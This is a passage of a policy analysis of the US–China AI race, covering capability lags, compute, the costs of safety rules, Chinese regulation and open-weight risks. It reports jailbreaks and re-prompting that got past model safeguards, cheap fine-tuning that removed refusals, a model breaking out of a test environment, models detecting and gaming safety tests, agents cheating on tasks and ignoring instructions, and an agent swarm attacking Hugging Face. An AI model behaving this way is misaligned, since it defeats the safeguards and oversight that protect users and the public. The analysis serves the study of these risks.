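Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, as measured by its own index. It has also found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models, open or closed, lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

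Followers look much closer to the leaders on some tests than on others. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests that Moonshot published in July, and ranked third in the world on one Artificial Analysis index. But when the British and American governments' testing institutes examined the same model's hacking ability that month, it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A company chooses which results to publish, and followers may also concentrate on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

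*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough comparison of models' hacking ability. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks and had it attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the networks it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

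| Who measured the gap | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

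Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, does not seem to have narrowed the gap in hacking further. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it the best open-weight model at hacking, but still more than half a year behind.

A lag of a few months matters little for ordinary work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate tasks do not need the smartest model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, so customers with short tasks may notice no difference. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure implies a lag of about 4.4 months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Followers could therefore take over much of the everyday use of AI now, but they would have to make the next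 advance themselves to take over the frontier.

### Computing power

That would be difficult with the computing power they have. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. Europe 2031 puts the Chinese share at about 11%, measured by electricity use. The American total is therefore roughly five to seven times the Chinese one. The gap between individual companies can be wider. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

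The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If China's capacity grows at that rate, it will reach today's American total in about 16 to 19 months. Yet China's models are only about four to seven months behind American models. This may be partly because American companies use much of their capacity to serve customers. Cleverer methods or copying must account for the rest of the difference.

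### What a safety rule costs the leader

The strongest argument that safety rules would not lose the race starts from this advantage in computing power. In a 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates what the American rules then under discussion would cost. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, and assumes that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion. Testing would then add a thousandth to the cost of training.

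People at AI companies told Alexander that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for the outside audits and location-reporting chips he expected safety advocates to ask for next. If American developers could train a model ten times as large as China's best before the rules, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

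Losing 2% of computing power would set a developer back about six days at the growth rate Stanford HAI reports. Alexander contrasts this with the sale of advanced chips to China. In the projections he cites, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if Washington allowed the sales. He finds it odd that some loud opponents of safety rules support selling the chips.

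He doubts that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. Rules that make developers protect their models against theft also keep those models from Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points but rejects the conclusion. He mainly objects that a company cannot keep safety work separate from its other work. Facebook's legal department makes up about 2.5% of its staff, he writes, but slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Engineers have to wait for approvals, and talented young researchers may prefer to work somewhere with less compliance. He adds that many proposed rules are vague and that rules tend to grow, as they did in finance after the 2008 crisis and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

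Krishnan does not measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he grants that they may prevent enough trouble to justify the delay. But he is right that delay matters more than expense. By the earlier arithmetic, a month's delay sets a developer back as much as losing about a tenth of its computing power, which is several times Alexander's whole estimate. The six-day estimate therefore holds only if testing runs alongside other work without stopping it.

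The evidence on whether rules grow is mixed. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA became looser within three years, and the EU postponed its AI duties for high-risk uses before they applied. But requests for AI rules have grown. By the end of 2026, Amodei was asking for mandatory testing, a government power to block releases and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Alexander's 2% does not cover a package like that. Krishnan concedes that most of the rules proposed when he wrote would not do serious damage, so he and Alexander disagree less about existing laws than about what those laws might lead to.

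Both also think China's intentions matter. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence and are content to follow closely while using AI in factories and weapons. Krishnan replies that this could change quickly, and that the head of DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence.

### Whether followers slow down too

The argument so far is based on the assumption that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed if American ones slowed down. Matt Sheehan, among others, thinks that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. If so, a rule that slowed American developers would also slow Chinese ones.

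Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. Half of its speed comes from its own research and half from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If a rule stopped the leader completely, the follower would catch up after about eight months and then continue at half its old speed. If the rule only halved the leader's speed, the follower would get closer but never overtake it. After a year it would be about two months behind, and its own models would be about two months less advanced than they would have been without the rule. But if all of the follower's speed came from its own research, it would catch up with the slowed leader after a year and then pull ahead.

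Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger one's answers, is the most direct form of copying. DeepSeek measured the benefit in its January 2025 paper on R1, its model that reasons at length before answering. A medium-sized model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits of AI may still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

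There is also evidence that Chinese companies have distilled American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic wants tighter controls on Chinese rivals, so it benefits from such accusations, and the number of messages does not show how much the Chinese models gained from them. Still, MiniMax's quick switch suggests that it found the leader's progress useful.

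The history of the gap between open and closed models fits the idea of towing fairly well. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a closed model pulls ahead and open models then close the gap. In its comparison, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's model at the time, while DeepSeek's V3 came within about a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. By then, OpenAI had moved on to models that reason at length. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls their position "perpetual catch-up". But a steady lag could also mean that both sides are advancing at the same speed for separate reasons, so the pattern alone doesn't show that towing is the cause.

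Chinese developers have made important advances of their own. DeepSeek invented a way for a model to store much less information about the text it is reading, which makes long documents cheaper to process. It also developed and published a simpler method of training a model by trial and error, which developers elsewhere have adopted. Chinese researchers wrote 41% of the top AI papers, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global (2026).

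DeepSeek developed R1 partly on its own and partly with help from OpenAI's example. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length produced much better answers, but it did not explain how to do it. DeepSeek worked out a method and published it, along with the model, 130 days later. Knowing that the approach worked saved DeepSeek from using scarce computing power on dead ends. Amodei's plan would deprive followers of some of this help if developers kept their best models private, and so would a rule that delayed releases. Followers would still get this help under a rule that limited training but let developers release models as usual.

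Nobody has seen a leading developer slow down long enough to test any of this. The June order lasted less than three weeks and did not stop Anthropic's research. In a longer slowdown, Chinese progress would probably slow too, given the evidence on distillation, but DeepSeek's inventions make it unlikely to stop. Followers' reliance on copying the leader also gives the least protection against short delays, because a follower four months behind still has four months of advances to copy.

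### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers face considerable regulation. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies that offer such services to the public to keep them from producing illegal content and to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

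A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The standard also tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers.

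The rules have kept expanding. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. In December of that year, the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. They would require a human to take over if a user threatened suicide. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, wrote support for AI research and stronger monitoring of AI risks into national law. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework also discusses loss of control and the risk of AI helping people with biological and chemical weapons, but companies do not have to follow it.

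The most important feature of the Interim Measures for the displacement claim is that they do not cover research, or services not offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore publish a model's weights for foreigners to run without showing that the model is safe in their hands. Chinese developers have a lot of practice in training models to refuse questions. But the law mostly requires them to do this for political and social content, so a chatbot that will not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests may still help someone break into a hospital's computers.

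### Tests of safeguards

Independent tests have found that Chinese models' safeguards against misuse are generally weak. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. AISI found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but asking again a few times got past the refusal.

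GLM-5.3 is the most worrying case so far. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu first gave the model only to trusted partners in August, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Zhipu also launched a service that uses the model to find software flaws so that the software's owners can fix them. The model later became openly available. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then found that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude.

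Fasano and colleagues published this research for Anthropic, a competitor, and compared GLM-5.3 with versions of Claude that had safeguards. But others agree that the model is dangerous if misused. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A model half a year behind the frontier is therefore capable enough to cause this kind of harm.

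The evidence is much more even on loss of control. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done similar things (The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026)). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research in which Chinese models went within months from almost never detecting that they were being tested to detecting it nearly as often as American ones. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the results for both countries' models could be too favourable.

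Moonshot has shown that a Chinese developer can take precautions that no law demands. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which roughly doubled its failure rate. The model was still far more capable and dangerous than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot may also have been thinking of its foreign customers. Mozilla reports that Washington had debated a ban on open models that summer before deciding against it.

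### Differences within one country

Nationality is a poor guide to how careful a developer is. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the grades ran from A to F, with scores out of about four:

| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
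|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and UK | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | China | D– | 0.98 |

The three leaders did clearly better than everyone else, but the two other American companies did about as badly as the Chinese ones. By this measure, a rule that moved work from Anthropic to DeepSeek would shift it to a less careful actor, but one that moved work from Meta to Zhipu would not. The index relies heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, which probably lowers Chinese companies' scores, because they tend to publish less about safety. It may also overrate a company that writes good policies and ignores them.

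Tests of models show a similar spread. In January 2025, Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on several models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them, and Meta's largest Llama model blocked only 4%.

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models differed almost as much as models from different companies, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8% of runs and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

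Cheating matters because an agent that fakes success on a programming task might also hide a mistake in more important work. But Gray Swan's figures measure only cheating, not whether a model would help a criminal, how well its developer protects the weights, or what the developer would do if it discovered a serious danger. OpenAI's model cheated least, yet an earlier swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

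Because American companies differ this much in how careful they are, a supporter of the displacement claim has to do more than make the usual comparison between the most careful American company and a typical Chinese one. An order against a single company, like the one in June, can send its customers to a careless rival in the same city. A law that binds every large American developer prevents that, and it would require the largest changes from the careless ones, some of which are no better than their Chinese competitors.

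### What is different about open weights

Some of Chinese developers' apparent carelessness comes from releasing models openly. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, ban users, and fix newly discovered weaknesses. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can keep copies and run them where nobody can monitor them.

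The remaining safeguards are inside the model, and users can remove most of them. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, spent less than $200 on extra training that removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models but preserved its general abilities. This works because a model trained to refuse a question usually still contains the information needed to answer it.

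Removing the knowledge itself is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the models did about as well on unrelated tasks as they did without filtering. They could still use dangerous information if a user included it in the prompt. Moonshot's result with the same general approach shows a further limit, because hacking depends largely on programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

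Openness also has advantages for safety. Outsiders can study how an open model works inside without the developer's permission, which they would need for a closed one. CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic could all examine GLM-5.3 without asking Zhipu. This also means that the public hears more about the faults of open models than about those of closed ones. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. Defenders can use open models to find flaws in their own software at low cost, though attackers benefit from the same low prices. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

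The delay before an open model catches up is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders in April 2026. By the time Fasano and colleagues judged that a comparable open model had arrived, five months later, those defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A rule that slowed only the leader would shorten this delay. Requiring the leader to give defenders early access would make better use of it.

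Chinese developers will not necessarily keep releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and claimed that it rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights. Its predecessor, Qwen3-Max, was also closed, although Alibaba has released the weights of many smaller models. A company trying to win users has good reason to give its models away, but less reason once people will pay for them. If the strongest Chinese models stayed closed, their developers could at least monitor and withdraw them, but foreign governments and researchers would find it harder to check whether they did.
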